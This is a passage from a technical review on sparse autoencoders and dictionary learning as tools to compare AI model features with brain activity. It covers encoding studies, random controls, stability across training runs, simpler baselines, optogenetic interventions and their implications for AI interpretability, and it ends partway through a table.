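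### General and specific latents

The Matryoshka autoencoder orders its latents from general to specific. The regressions selected the first and most general 128, which make up 0.4% of the dictionary, far more often than expected from their number. A model restricted to these 128 predicted the language areas better than one that could choose from all the others, and it also did better on the voxels chosen for difficulty or abstractness. The general latents also did best in the story dataset.

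One possible explanation is that specific latents are rarely active, so that 200 sentences contain too few examples to fit their weights. Lepori and colleagues checked how many latents in each group were active:

| Latents, from general to specific | Active in at least 1 of 200 sentences | Active in at least 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 128 | 122 | 45 |
| 129 to 512 | 342 | 48 |
| 513 to 2,048 | 1,186 | 41 |
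| 2,049 to 8,192 | 3,397 | 51 |
| 8,193 to 32,768 | 5,921 | 37 |

Every group contains roughly the same number of frequently active latents, so a complete lack of examples can't explain the result. But more than a third of the active latents in the first group occur in at least 50 sentences, compared with fewer than 1% in the last group, where the regression has to select the useful latents from among thousands of others that could match by chance. A fairer comparison would give the regression the same number of candidates from each group, matched for how often they are active.

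Lepori and colleagues mention another explanation, that each voxel pools so many neurons that only general properties remain detectable. They reply that general latents could also have been irrelevant to the brain. That is true, and it makes the success of the first 128 latents informative, but it doesn't rule out more specific features in individual neurons. Electrode recordings would be a better test of that.

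### Semantic latents in larger language models

In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) grouped latents by type instead of generality. They wanted to explain the well-known finding that the middle layers of language models predict brain responses best. They decomposed the activity of GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.1-8B into 16,000 to 32,000 latents per layer and sorted these into categories. Human raters checked the categories with good agreement (a κ of at least 0.74, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

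Semantic latents alone recovered 94% of the peak encoding performance, which the abstract reports as a correlation of 0.285. They outperformed variance-matched baselines by 1.31 standard deviations (p < 0.001). The matching matters because a group of latents with more total variance can predict brain responses better in a regression, whatever the latents mean.

Meaning and grammar are correlated in ordinary text, so grammatical latents might also recover a large share on their own, and the 94% does not imply that all other latents account for only 6%. Removing the semantic latents and measuring how much prediction accuracy falls would show what only they contribute. A correlation of 0.285 corresponds to only about 8% of the variance, unless the researchers already corrected it for noise.

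### Matching voxels with visual latents

In *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders with an expansion factor of 16 on every layer of six vision models. They then matched each voxel in the Natural Scenes Dataset to the single latent whose activations across the pictures were most similar to the voxel's responses, without fitting a regression. They had standardised both sets of values, so the similarity measure equals a correlation.

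The highest correlation between a voxel and its best-matching latent was 0.76, but the average was between 0.20 and 0.29, depending on the participant. Choosing the best of many latents inflates these figures slightly. A vision transformer with 12 layers of 768 dimensions would have about 147,000 latents at this expansion factor. With 9,000 pictures, the best of that many unrelated latents would reach a correlation of about 0.05 by chance.

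The matched latents fitted what neuroscientists know about the brain areas. For example, those for the fusiform face area responded to faces, and those for the visual word form area responded to text. But for most voxels, a single latent captured only part of the response. When Mao and colleagues trained encoders to predict the responses from the models' activity, the average correlation was 0.34, compared with 0.24 for single latents, so the encoders explained roughly twice as much variance.

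For the comparison, Mao and colleagues also left out the ReLU, the step that makes the latents sparse, so each latent's value is a linear function of the vision model's dense activity. The sparsity penalty had influenced the latents' directions during training, but a regression on the dense activity could reproduce every value. The matches therefore show that activity along some directions in vision models resembles voxel responses, but not that sparse activations do.

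### Prototypes instead of autoencoders

*Prototypes of the Mind* (Chen, Ahn and Tsao, 2026) obtained better predictions from a different sparse model. They divided each picture into an 8 × 8 grid and described every square as a weighted combination of at most 128 of 1,000 learned "prototypes". They trained the model to predict the features of the next square from the preceding ones. A second network learned which parts of the picture to emphasise and predicted each voxel's response from the prototypes with a linear regression.

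With features from the vision model DINOv3, the average correlation across eight brain areas was 0.394 for the prototypes, compared with 0.338 for a linear regression on the original features. A nonlinear model from earlier work was more accurate than the prototypes. For two other vision models, the prototypes also improved predictions in all eight areas, but made them worse in the retrosplenial cortex, which was not among the eight.

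The improvement may have little to do with sparsity. The prototype model includes four attention layers that combine information from different parts of the picture, and it learns which parts to use. When Chen and colleagues allowed more prototypes to be active at once, the correlation fell by only about 0.01. Comparing the model with a dense one that has the same attention layers and training task would show how much the prototypes contribute.

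Chen and colleagues also compared the prototypes with a standard sparse autoencoder trained on DINOv3. They say that the autoencoder predicted brain responses less well, but their tables of prediction results don't include it. They also present the pictures that most activated the five highest-weighted features for each of three brain areas. For the occipital face area, the prototypes' pictures showed close-up faces, while the autoencoder's showed both faces and text. For the extrastriate body area, the prototypes' pictures showed sports scenes, while the autoencoder's showed close-up faces and animals that were hardly moving. The autoencoder's pictures for the parahippocampal place area were more coherent and mostly showed outdoor scenes.

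This is a reason not to assume that every autoencoder finds clean visual features, but it is not a general result about autoencoders. Fifteen latents from one vision model are a small sample, and they were selected by their regression weights, not by how easy they were to interpret.

### Superposition and measures of similarity

Besides making regression weights ambiguous, superposition may make a network and a brain look less similar than they are. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) shows this first for measures that pair each unit in one system with a unit in the other and average the correlations. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If a unit in one system represents a single feature and its partner mixes that feature equally with two others, their correlation is 1/√3, or about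 0.58. If one system mixes features equally in the pairs (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on, and the other in the pairs (2, 3), (4, 5) and so on, matched units share one of their two features and have a correlation of 0.5. The score is far below 1 even though both systems represent the same features. A sparse method that recovered the features exactly from both systems would raise it to 1.

A regression can recombine units, so it is less sensitive to their arrangement, but superposition can still limit it. For example, the two neurons that represent a tone, a light and an air puff can't fully predict a voxel that responds only to the puff, because any linear combination of them that responds to the puff also responds to the tone or the light. If the three features are uncorrelated and equally variable, the best combination explains half of the voxel's variance. With three latents that recover the features,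 the regression could predict the voxel perfectly.

Longon and colleagues tested the idea on small networks that compressed 64 features, each present 10% of the time, into 8, 16 or 32 units. Two networks of the same size, trained from different starting points, arranged their shared features differently. Comparing latents instead of units sharply raised the matching score for the networks with 16 and 32 units. It lowered the score for those with 8 units, possibly because the two networks had few features in common. The researchers used autoencoders with random weights as a control, since a larger and sparser set of units might raise the score by itself.

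They found similar increases in the deep layers of image classifiers. With regression, the score rose only when they predicted one network's original units from the other network's latents. This is plausible because a regression can combine separate features more easily than it can separate mixed ones. They also report that latents improved predictions of fMRI responses in the Natural Scenes Dataset.

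Studies that compared dense and sparse features disagree on whether this matters in practice:

| Study | Stimuli | Sparse features compared with dense ones |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng and Gallant | stories | about equal |
| Lepori and colleagues | sentences | Matryoshka about equal, JumpReLU slightly worse |
| Longon and colleagues | photographs | better |
| Chen and colleagues | photographs | prototypes better |

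If superposition strongly reduced the scores of dense models, sparse features should improve scores in language too. But an autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction loses some of the network's information, which could cancel the benefit. It is also hard to fit weights for thousands of latents in small experiments. In vision, scores can improve for reasons other than removing superposition, because the latents are a larger, nonlinear set of predictors and the prototypes come with additional attention layers.

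### What a good prediction leaves open

A latent can predict brain responses well without being a feature of the brain. One of the two latents that Lepori and colleagues' regressions selected most often in the language areas is active on the first token of a text, whatever the text is about. Averaging over the sentence divides this activation by the number of tokens, so an activation of 12 becomes 1 in a sentence of 12 tokens and 0.8 in a sentence of 15. All the sentences had the same number of words, but Gemma splits rare words into several tokens, so the average is lower for sentences with rare words. Brain responses also depend on how rare the words are, so the latent predicts them well even though the brain does not divide words into Gemma's tokens.

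A latent with a sensible meaning may still not correspond to a single feature in the brain, because the rotation problem also applies to the regression. Any invertible recombination of the latents gives the same predictions once the weights change to match. A brain area might have one feature for social relationships, which the regression builds from separate latents for people, emotions and pronouns. Or it might have several features that the language model combines into one latent.

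Lasso favours dictionaries that need few latents per voxel, but a small number doesn't necessarily mean that the latents match the brain's own features. Lepori and colleagues found that, in the language areas, regressions on the dense activity selected about as many dimensions as regressions on Matryoshka latents did. In Chen and colleagues' first participant, the four highest-weighted prototypes achieved about half of the full model's correlation, and the top 64 achieved only 79%. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* reports that different training runs are likely to produce different dictionaries. Several of these could predict the same voxels equally well.

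Researchers can make the test stricter by limiting how the regression combines features. Mao and colleagues allowed only one latent per voxel, and Lepori and colleagues fixed the signs of the weights when they transferred latents between voxels. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* describes a similar restriction without an autoencoder, in which only a network's face-selective units may predict the brain's face areas. If a prediction remains accurate under such limits, the network's features resemble the brain's responses more closely, though only for the stimuli in the experiment.

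New stimuli can separate features that usually occur together. Chen and colleagues trained an image generator that turns prototypes back into pictures, and used it to strengthen the prototypes with the largest weights for face areas. The predicted responses of these areas rose by 81%, compared with 24% when they strengthened random prototypes. However, they used the same encoding model to choose the prototypes and to predict the responses to the new pictures, so the result mainly shows that the generator and the model are consistent with each other. Showing the pictures to people in a scanner would test whether the brain responds as predicted.

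## Tests that separate real features from products of the method

A latent can have a sensible label and predict brain responses well, yet still be a product of the sparsity rule, the stimuli or the labelling procedure. AI researchers check for this by applying the method to random networks, retraining it from a different starting point, comparing it with simpler methods, and changing a latent's activation to see how the network's behaviour responds. Neuroscientists can adapt all of these checks, although the last is much harder in a living brain.

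### Random controls

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so an autoencoder cannot find learned features in it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used such networks as a control in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. In another control, they gave the trained models a new random vector in place of each token, even when a word repeated.

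For each autoencoder, a language model wrote explanations of 100 latents based on passages that activated them. It then used each explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that activated the latent. In the largest Pythia model, latents from the trained and random versions scored about equally well. Only the noise input brought the scores close to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower, which agrees with an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues for a one-layer model.

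This is probably because text is already sparse. Most words are rare, and even a random network produces similar activity each time it processes the same word, so a latent can respond to a single word and be easy to explain. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models, as expected if those layers represent more abstract properties, while latents in random models tended to stay tied to one or a few tokens. A high score therefore shows that a latent has a consistent trigger, but not that the network learned anything complex.

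A test with known answers separates trained from random networks much better. Shi and colleagues describe one such test, which Karvonen and colleagues (2024) ran on a model trained on records of chess games. The best dictionaries scored 0.48 for how well their latents identified properties of the board, compared with 0.11 for a random model. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the correct answers, scored 0.98.

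This test needed a further control because pieces on their starting squares are easy to guess. An early layer scored 0.52 on how well its latents reconstruct the board, but only 0.01 when the researchers ignored those pieces. Recordings from repetitive tasks have the same problem, because a latent that follows the usual course of a trial will correlate with anything that happens at a fixed time in it.

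*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes controls that randomise the autoencoder instead of the network. In one, the dictionary patterns keep their random starting values, and training adjusts only the other weights. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, and fully trained ones scored 0.90. On a test that edits latents to change the model's output, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. However, Shi and colleagues cite a more specific test, control of a single task in GPT-2, in which an autoencoder with random patterns did markedly worse than trained ones.

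Neuroscientists can't randomise a brain's connections and record from it again, so they randomise the recording instead. Suppose a mouse sees each of eight gratings 100 times. If researchers shuffle the trials of each grating separately for every neuron, each neuron keeps its average response to each grating but loses the fluctuations it shares with other neurons. Latents that disappear after this shuffle depended on those shared fluctuations. If the researchers also shuffle trials across gratings, the responses to particular gratings disappear too, and an autoencoder that still finds latents for them is fitting noise. In continuous recordings, researchers can shift the behaviour by several minutes relative to the neural activity. Both signals still change as slowly as before, so researchers can use the shifted data to measure how often latents match behaviour by chance.

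Shuffling removes correlations between neurons, which even PCA can detect. A stricter control keeps these correlations by drawing random samples from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the recording. Suppose two neurons each carry one feature. Each feature is present in 10% of samples, independently of the other, with a strength of 10 or −10 equally often. The average L1 norm is 2.0 on the true axes and about 2.7 on axes turned by 45 degrees, so a sparsity penalty favours the true axes. For the Gaussian samples, the average norm is about 5.0 at every angle. These samples have no preferred axes, so any axes an autoencoder finds in them come from the method or from chance.

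The surrogate samples do not belong to any stimulus, so they cannot be used to test labels. They can show whether an autoencoder needs fewer active latents to reconstruct the real recording than the surrogate. Real spike counts are never negative and often zero, so they could require fewer latents even if the neurons had no joint features. A better surrogate would therefore also match the distribution of each neuron's activity.

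The best random controls in brain studies so far use real data in which the method should find nothing. Sparse Component Analysis (SCA) passed two such tests, on steady preparatory activity and on motor units. Neither test checks whether the data's covariance alone could explain the result.

BrainExplore's automatic labels need their own control, because people readily see patterns in small sets of examples. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) in which annotators looked for a common theme in the sentences that most activated one unit of the language model BERT. They found one in 80% of cases, compared with 82% when the sentences were those that most activated a random direction and only 14% when the sentences were chosen at random. The equivalent control in fMRI would be to label and score random mixtures of voxels in the same way as the learned patterns.

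### Place-like latents without a brain

An autoencoder can also produce latents that look like a known type of brain cell. In *Discretization of continuous input spaces in the hippocampal autoencoder*, Amil, Freire and Verschure (2024) used no neural recordings. They trained autoencoders with 1,000 latents on images from Animal-AI, a virtual environment for testing artificial agents. Their "dense" autoencoders only had to reconstruct the images, while their "sparse" ones also had a penalty for correlated latents. The researchers found this penalty more reliable than an L1 penalty.

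Most latents in the sparse autoencoders were active in only one or two places, like place cells in the hippocampus, while many in the dense autoencoders were active almost everywhere. A linear decoder could read position equally well from both, so the sparsity penalty had changed how the latents represented position without adding information about it.

Amil and colleagues present this as a possible explanation of how the hippocampus forms place cells. It also makes place-like latents in a neural recording weak evidence about the brain, because a sparse autoencoder may divide the cage into patches even if the population of neurons represents position smoothly. A latent active in one corner, the kind of result NLDisco is meant to find, would not show that the brain has a separate feature for that corner.

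When Amil and colleagues trained autoencoders on sounds, the latents covered the whole range of frequencies but clustered around those presented most often. Latents from a recording of a mouse's neurons might similarly cluster around the places where the mouse spends most of its time. To check, researchers could simulate neurons whose activity varies smoothly along the mouse's real path and count how many place-like latents the autoencoder finds.

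### Stability across training runs

If the data determine the features, two autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with TopK autoencoders that saw the same data in the same order. They paired latents one-to-one across autoencoders to maximize the average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder weights and its dictionary pattern both matched it to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

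Autoencoders with 32,768 latents trained on the language model Pythia 160M shared only 42% of them. Those with about 131,000 latents trained on the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the unshared latents were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. The overlap fell with larger dictionaries and more active latents, and rose with longer training. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a network's activity but not a complete list of the features the network uses.

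The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared autoencoders of different sizes trained on GPT-2. In an autoencoder with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in a smaller one with 768. Adding such latents to the smaller autoencoder usually improved its reconstruction, so it had been missing information.

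Larger dictionaries capture more features, but they also contain latents that combine several features. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, with 2,304 latents, on the 49,152 dictionary patterns of a first. It explained 55% of the variance in these patterns, using about four active latents per pattern. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into latents for science, famous people and Germany, among others. Training for sparsity favours such combinations even when the features are independent. If each picture shows one of three shapes in one of three colours, a dictionary with a latent for each of the nine coloured shapes needs only one active latent per picture, while a dictionary with separate latents for each colour and each shape needs two.

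Separate training runs can produce similar dictionaries. Shi and colleagues report that Leask's team also trained two dictionaries of 3,072 latents from different starting points, and 94% of the latents in one had a close counterpart in the other. This criterion was looser than Paulo and Belrose's because it compared only the dictionary patterns and allowed several latents to share a counterpart. Shi and colleagues also cite Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that the unstable latents lay in a subspace that reappeared in every run, although the directions within it changed. This resembles the rotation problem. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* notes that the activations often differ between runs even if the dictionary is fairly stable, so comparing the patterns alone is not enough.

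*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to make dictionaries more consistent between runs. An archetypal autoencoder requires each dictionary pattern to be a weighted average of real activity samples. In practice, the researchers use weighted averages of 32,000 cluster centres and allow a small deviation. On the image model DINOv2, matched patterns from different runs had an average similarity of 0.93, compared with 0.54 for an ordinary TopK autoencoder, and reconstruction was almost as accurate.

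Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, attribute this improvement to the starting point. Archetypal autoencoders begin training with the cluster centres as their patterns, so two runs agree perfectly before they have learned anything. Brzozowski and Chung gave an ordinary TopK autoencoder the same starting patterns and measured the distance between the dictionaries of two runs, where 0 means identical:

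| Autoencoder | DINOv2 | Pythia 160M |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

The ordinary autoencoder with a shared start was the most stable. When both autoencoders started from random patterns on Pythia, the distance after 50 million tokens was about 0.35 for the archetypal one and 0.17 for the ordinary one, so the archetypal constraint slowed convergence. These experiments used only one set of training settings, and all the images were of rabbits.

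They also do not settle another of Fel and colleagues' results. In DINOv2's activity for collages of known objects, archetypal latents identified the objects with about 95% accuracy, compared with 81% for TopK latents. The difference is larger than it looks because each collage contained 4 objects from a set of 9 to 20, so a latent that never activated would already be right 56% to 80% of the time.

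Tolooshams and colleagues started training DUNL from a kernel shaped like the whisker's velocity. Repeated runs could agree on that shape for the same reason archetypal runs agree, so neuroscientists should vary the starting point when they test stability.

Brzozowski and Chung also show that cosine similarity makes patterns look alike if the data have a large mean, a problem that is probably worse in brain recordings. Suppose two neurons each fire 10 times a second on average. The samples (11, 10) and (10, 11) have a cosine similarity above 0.99, although their deviations from the average, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are perpendicular. In Pythia, subtracting the mean reduced the average similarity between cluster centres from 0.36 to almost zero.

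A feature that appears in different people or animals is more convincing than one that appears only in repeated runs of the method on a single recording. The food and music components both appeared again in new participants.

However, stability doesn't prove that a feature is real. PCA, for example, returns the same components every time, even if each one mixes several features. Instability is more informative, because it shows that the data and the method do not determine the features uniquely.

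### Simpler baselines

A sparse autoencoder is worth using only if it does something that a simpler method cannot. The simplest alternative is to use the network's own neurons. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Marks and colleagues (2025) of how Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 100 latents explained most of the model's behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. This seemed to be strong evidence that latents are better units than neurons.

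*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, ICML 2026), however, reports that MLP neurons, the units in a transformer's feed-forward layers, are as sparse a basis as autoencoder latents. On the same agreement benchmark, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. In another task, the model had to name the capital of the state in which a city lies. Small sets of neurons encoded separate steps, such as finding the state, and the researchers could change the answer by changing those neurons' activity. The earlier gap between latents and neurons may therefore have depended on how researchers measured and selected the neurons.

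Sparse autoencoders have also done poorly on practical tasks. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that classifiers built from latents were worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting kinds of harmful requests that were missing from the training data. The team then made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

Shi and colleagues cite two further comparisons from 2025. In one, Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers under difficult conditions, including scarce data and wrong labels. In every condition, classifiers trained on latents did worse on average than logistic regression on the original activity. Ready-made features might be expected to help most when data is scarce, as it usually is in neuroscience.

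Wu and colleagues compared ways of making a model write about a chosen concept. On a scale from 0 to 2, asking it directly scored 0.89. Adding the difference between the model's average activity with and without the concept scored 0.24, and using autoencoder latents scored 0.17. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later showed that latents chosen with labelled examples did much better, though still worse than asking. Some of the failure therefore came from choosing the wrong latents rather than from the dictionary.

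These comparisons use concepts that researchers had already named, so they do not measure whether an autoencoder can find features that nobody thought to look for. Finding such features is the main reason to use an autoencoder on a brain recording, but it should then find more than researchers can with single neurons, PCA, ICA or NMF. In brain studies, NMF separated signals almost as well as DUNL and SCA, and BrainExplore's autoencoder clearly beat ICA only on measured responses.

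Single neurons deserve more attention as a baseline. If a population's neurons are already selective, as Zhou and Klindt's theory predicts under some conditions, a dictionary may only combine or split features that the neurons represent separately. Researchers could test this by giving single neurons and latents the same number of attempts to match a behaviour, then comparing the best matches on new data.

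### Interventions

In an artificial network, researchers can change a latent's activation, run the network again and observe the effect. Marks and colleagues, as described by Shi and colleagues, used this method to correct a classifier that identified people's professions. In its training data, gender predicted profession perfectly. A person examined 67 latents that influenced the classifier and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy for the group with the worst results rose from 24% to 76%. Switching off 55 random latents instead did not change that group's accuracy.

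Ablating latents inside a neural decoder such as POYO+ is just as easy, but it tests only the decoder. To test whether the brain uses a dictionary pattern, researchers have to change the activity of the animal's neurons.

Holographic optogenetics is the most precise way to do this. The neurons carry a light-sensitive protein that makes them fire when illuminated, and a hologram divides a laser beam into many spots, each aimed at one cell. If the neurons also carry a calcium indicator, researchers can record a population, choose a group of neurons, stimulate it and watch how the rest respond.

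In 2019, James Marshel, Karl Deisseroth and colleagues used this method in the visual cortex of mice that had learned to distinguish two orientations of a grating. When the researchers stimulated neurons that preferred one orientation, the mice responded as if they had seen a grating at that orientation. The stimulation also activated other neurons with similar preferences, and the resulting activity resembled the response to a real grating. In the same year, Luis Carrillo-Reid, Rafael Yuste and colleagues used a statistical model of the recorded activity to choose neurons that could reactivate a larger group. Stimulating as few as two of them could affect how well mice performed a visual task.

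These experiments show that activating a chosen group of neurons can change behaviour in a specific way. But an animal can also learn to respond to a group that has no natural meaning. Henry Dalgleish, Michael Häusser and colleagues (2020) trained mice to report stimulation of the part of the cortex that processes touch from the whiskers. The mice could detect when as few as about 14 neurons were activated. So a response to stimulation is not enough to show that the group represents a feature.

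To test a dictionary pattern, researchers could stimulate the neurons with the largest weights and check for the behaviour that the latent's label predicts. They would need to compare the result with stimulating random groups of the same size that produce the same amount of activity, just as Marks and colleagues compared their chosen latents with random ones. They would also have to silence the neurons with negative weights at the same time, which requires a different light-sensitive protein. Because stimulation spreads through the network, they should also check that the resulting activity matches the pattern.

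Van der Plas and colleagues' zebrafish assemblies would be good candidates for this test, because the fish are transparent and some assemblies match circuits with known effects on movement. The test would not work for a DUNL kernel, because a kernel describes the time course of a response, not a group of neurons. It would not work for fMRI patterns either, because no available method can impose a chosen pattern of activity on the voxels of a human brain.

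### The brain studies compared

None of the brain studies in the table stimulated the patterns it found. Most have some evidence of stability or an advantage over a simpler method, but four of the nine have no random control. A dash means there seems to be no published result.

| Study | Random control | Stability | Simpler baseline | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolooshams and colleagues, DUNL | control fibre gave an almost flat kernel | similar salience and value kernels from different starting points | NMF came close | none |
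| Zimnik and colleagues, SCA | no false separation of steady activity | one worm's patterns predicted other worms' behaviour | clearer than PCA; as clear as NMF, with better reconstruction | none |
| Amematsro and colleagues, SCA | no sparse factors in motor units | about 26 and 24 factors in two monkeys | – | none |
| van der Plas and colleagues, zebrafish | – | – | assemblies easier to locate than PCA components | none |
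| Norman-Haignere and colleagues, music | – | very similar component in ten new people | more selective than single voxels | none |
| Khosla and colleagues, food | no equally selective component for seven other categories | same component in new people and a separate dataset | better than the best voxels for food, but not for faces | none |
| Wasserman and colleagues, BrainExplore | random regions, but no random patterns | overlap between people above chance in six of nine regions | clearly better than ICA only on measured responses | none |
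| Freeman and colleagues, POYO+ | – | cell-type result held in eight autoencoders, all on one decoder | narrower tuning than the original activity, but less accurate predictions | ablation in the decoder only |
| Lepori and colleagues, sentences | – | 11 of the 15 most selected latents recurred in separate halves of the data | about as accurate as dense activity | none |

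## What results in brains imply for AI interpretability

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so AI researchers cannot directly check whether a sparse autoencoder has found them. Neuroscience has some established findings, such as the fusiform face area's response to faces. Brains may therefore seem to provide an independent test of the method, with results that should raise or lower our trust in it for AI.

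### The argument from success

If a method recovers established neuroscience findings without being given them, it probably finds real features elsewhere too. DUNL did this with the value signal in dopamine neurons, and BrainExplore did it with scene patterns in scene areas.

How much a success should count depends on how often the method would produce plausible features anyway. As an invented example, suppose that a sparse autoencoder yields plausible features in 90% of systems that have sparse features and in 70% of systems that lack them. Someone gives a brain area a 50% chance of having sparse features, and then sees plausible latents from it. The probability should rise to only

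$$\frac{0.9\times 0.5}{0.9\times 0.5+0.7\times 0.5}=\frac{0.45}{0.80}\approx 56\% .$$

If only 10% of systems without sparse features yielded plausible latents, the same observation would raise the probability to 90%. Nobody knows the real rate, but it may well be high, since autoencoders found easily explained latents in random language models and place-like latents without any brain data. The 56% also applies only to the brain area, so confidence about a language model, a different system, should rise even less.

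In the example, five independent successes would raise the probability from 50% to 78%. But several brain studies use the same dataset or similar automatic labels, so they can all go wrong in the same way.

Unpublished failures weaken the evidence further. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, warns that a method can seem more useful than it is because failed analyses go unreported. Suppose a researcher tries three independent versions of the autoencoder and reports whichever gives plausible features. At least one version will give plausible features in 99.9% of systems with sparse features and in 97.3% of those without, so a reported success raises the probability that a system has sparse features from 50% to only about 51%.

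The rediscovered features are also easy to find. Faces and scenes evoke strong responses in large patches of cortex, and neuroscientists found these responses with much simpler methods. AI researchers, by contrast, want to find latents that may be active on only one token in a million. NMF also found many of the easy features, so rediscovering them is no reason to trust an autoencoder more than NMF.

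The success of sparse dictionary learning in the visual cortex is not independent evidence, because sparse coding began as a theory of how the visual cortex works. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) describes a proposal that brain areas use sparse dictionary learning to communicate. One area sends a compressed version of its sparse activity through a few connecting neurons, and the receiving area learns a dictionary that restores the original. If brains do this, sparse dictionaries suit them for a reason that need not apply to language models. The objection is weaker for the motor cortex, because the theory did not originate there and codes there are often less sparse.

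Lindsay argues that finding an unexpected mechanism is much stronger evidence for a method than finding a known answer, because researchers who know the answer may steer the analysis towards it. The food component in the visual cortex was unexpected, but it came from NMF and its label is in doubt. BrainExplore's unexpected patterns still need an experiment to confirm them.

### The argument from failure

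The opposite argument is that poor results in brains should lower trust in the method. With the same invented numbers, the autoencoder yields no plausible features in 10% of systems that have sparse features and in 30% of those that don't. A failure would then lower the probability that a system has sparse features from 50% to 25%, a much larger change than a success would produce.

But this assumes the recording is good enough for the method to work. Suppose the data are so poor that the autoencoder fails in 80% of systems with sparse features and 90% of those without. A failure then lowers the probability of sparse features only to 47%.

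Brain recordings are partial, noisy and short, and missing neurons can distort results as well as hide features. *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions* (2017) shows mathematically that unrecorded neurons can greatly change the connections inferred between recorded ones. If one neuron influences another both directly and through unrecorded cells, the measured effect combines the two. Unrecorded cells can also create correlations between recorded neurons, which a sparse autoencoder relies on even though it doesn't estimate connections.

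Poor recordings do not explain every failure, because Plascencia's autoencoders failed on synthetic data with no noise and no missing units. In a simple case with two features, one of which occurs only with the other, the best solution to the exact sparse-coding problem is known to merge them. Plascencia's autoencoders never merged features, which suggests that training did not reach the solution with the lowest loss. Leask and colleagues found latents in GPT-2 that combined several features, even though the researchers could record every unit.

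When a sparse autoencoder fails on neural recordings, the cause may be the recording, the autoencoder's training, or a lack of sparse features in the brain. Only a problem with training would clearly matter for AI. To tell these causes apart, researchers need a system they can record completely and whose features they already know.

### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

The best-known precedent is *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017), which applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers understand this chip completely, and the simulation gives the state of all 3,510 transistors without noise, so a poor result could not be due to a poor recording. The study treated three video games as the chip's "behaviours" and simulated only the start-up of each.

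"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" removed one transistor at a time from a simulated microprocessor that ran video games. In 1,565 cases nothing happened, and in 1,560 cases no game would start. The other 385 transistors were necessary for only some of the games. They perform simple operations, such as part of an addition, that those games happened to need, so it would be wrong to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". Ablating a latent can mislead in the same way, because a latent that affects a task does not necessarily represent that task.

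Some transistors also seemed tuned to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none of those shown was directly involved in producing it.

In the test most similar to sparse dictionary learning, Jonas and Kording used NMF to reduce the chip's activity during Space Invaders to six components, which they compared with 25 known signals. Two components followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. NMF did well by the standard of the argument from success. But its components did not reveal how the chip reads an instruction, carries it out and stores the result, which shows that a decomposition can find real signals and still explain little about how a system works.

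Jonas and Kording did not test sparse autoencoders, and they accept that one should be careful about generalising from a chip to a brain. Lindsay considers artificial neural networks a better test because they share more properties with brains, such as units that add up weighted inputs and codes spread over many units. She proposes four grades for the result of an analysis:

1. It shows nothing interpretable.
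2. It gives some intuition but does not suggest a specific experiment.
3. It suggests a specific experiment.
4. The experiment confirms it.

For example, an analysis of a network that classifies noisy digits might separate the network's activity into components for the digit and components for the noise. If removing the noise components improves the classification, the analysis reaches the fourth grade. NMF on the chip arguably reached only the second grade, and most brain studies of sparse dictionaries have reached the third at best.

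### Degrading an artificial network's activity

A more direct experiment would make an artificial network as hard to study as a brain. Researchers would start with a network that has some known features, such as a model trained on chess games, whose activity contains the position of each piece. They would choose features that a sparse autoencoder can recover from the complete activity, and then degrade that activity in three ways:

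1. Record only a random subset of the units, for example 200 out of 1,000.
2. Add noise that matches a real recording, such as Poisson noise for spike counts. To imitate calcium imaging, they would also blur the activity over time.
3. Cut the sample to the length of a real experiment, such as 108,000 frames for an hour of imaging.

They should apply each change separately as well as together, to find out which one does the most damage. They should also train a linear probe on the same degraded data. The probe shows whether the information is still there for the autoencoder to find. The results would help explain a failure in a comparable brain recording:

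| Probe on degraded activity | Autoencoder on degraded activity | Likely reason for a failure in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| fails | fails | the recording loses the features |
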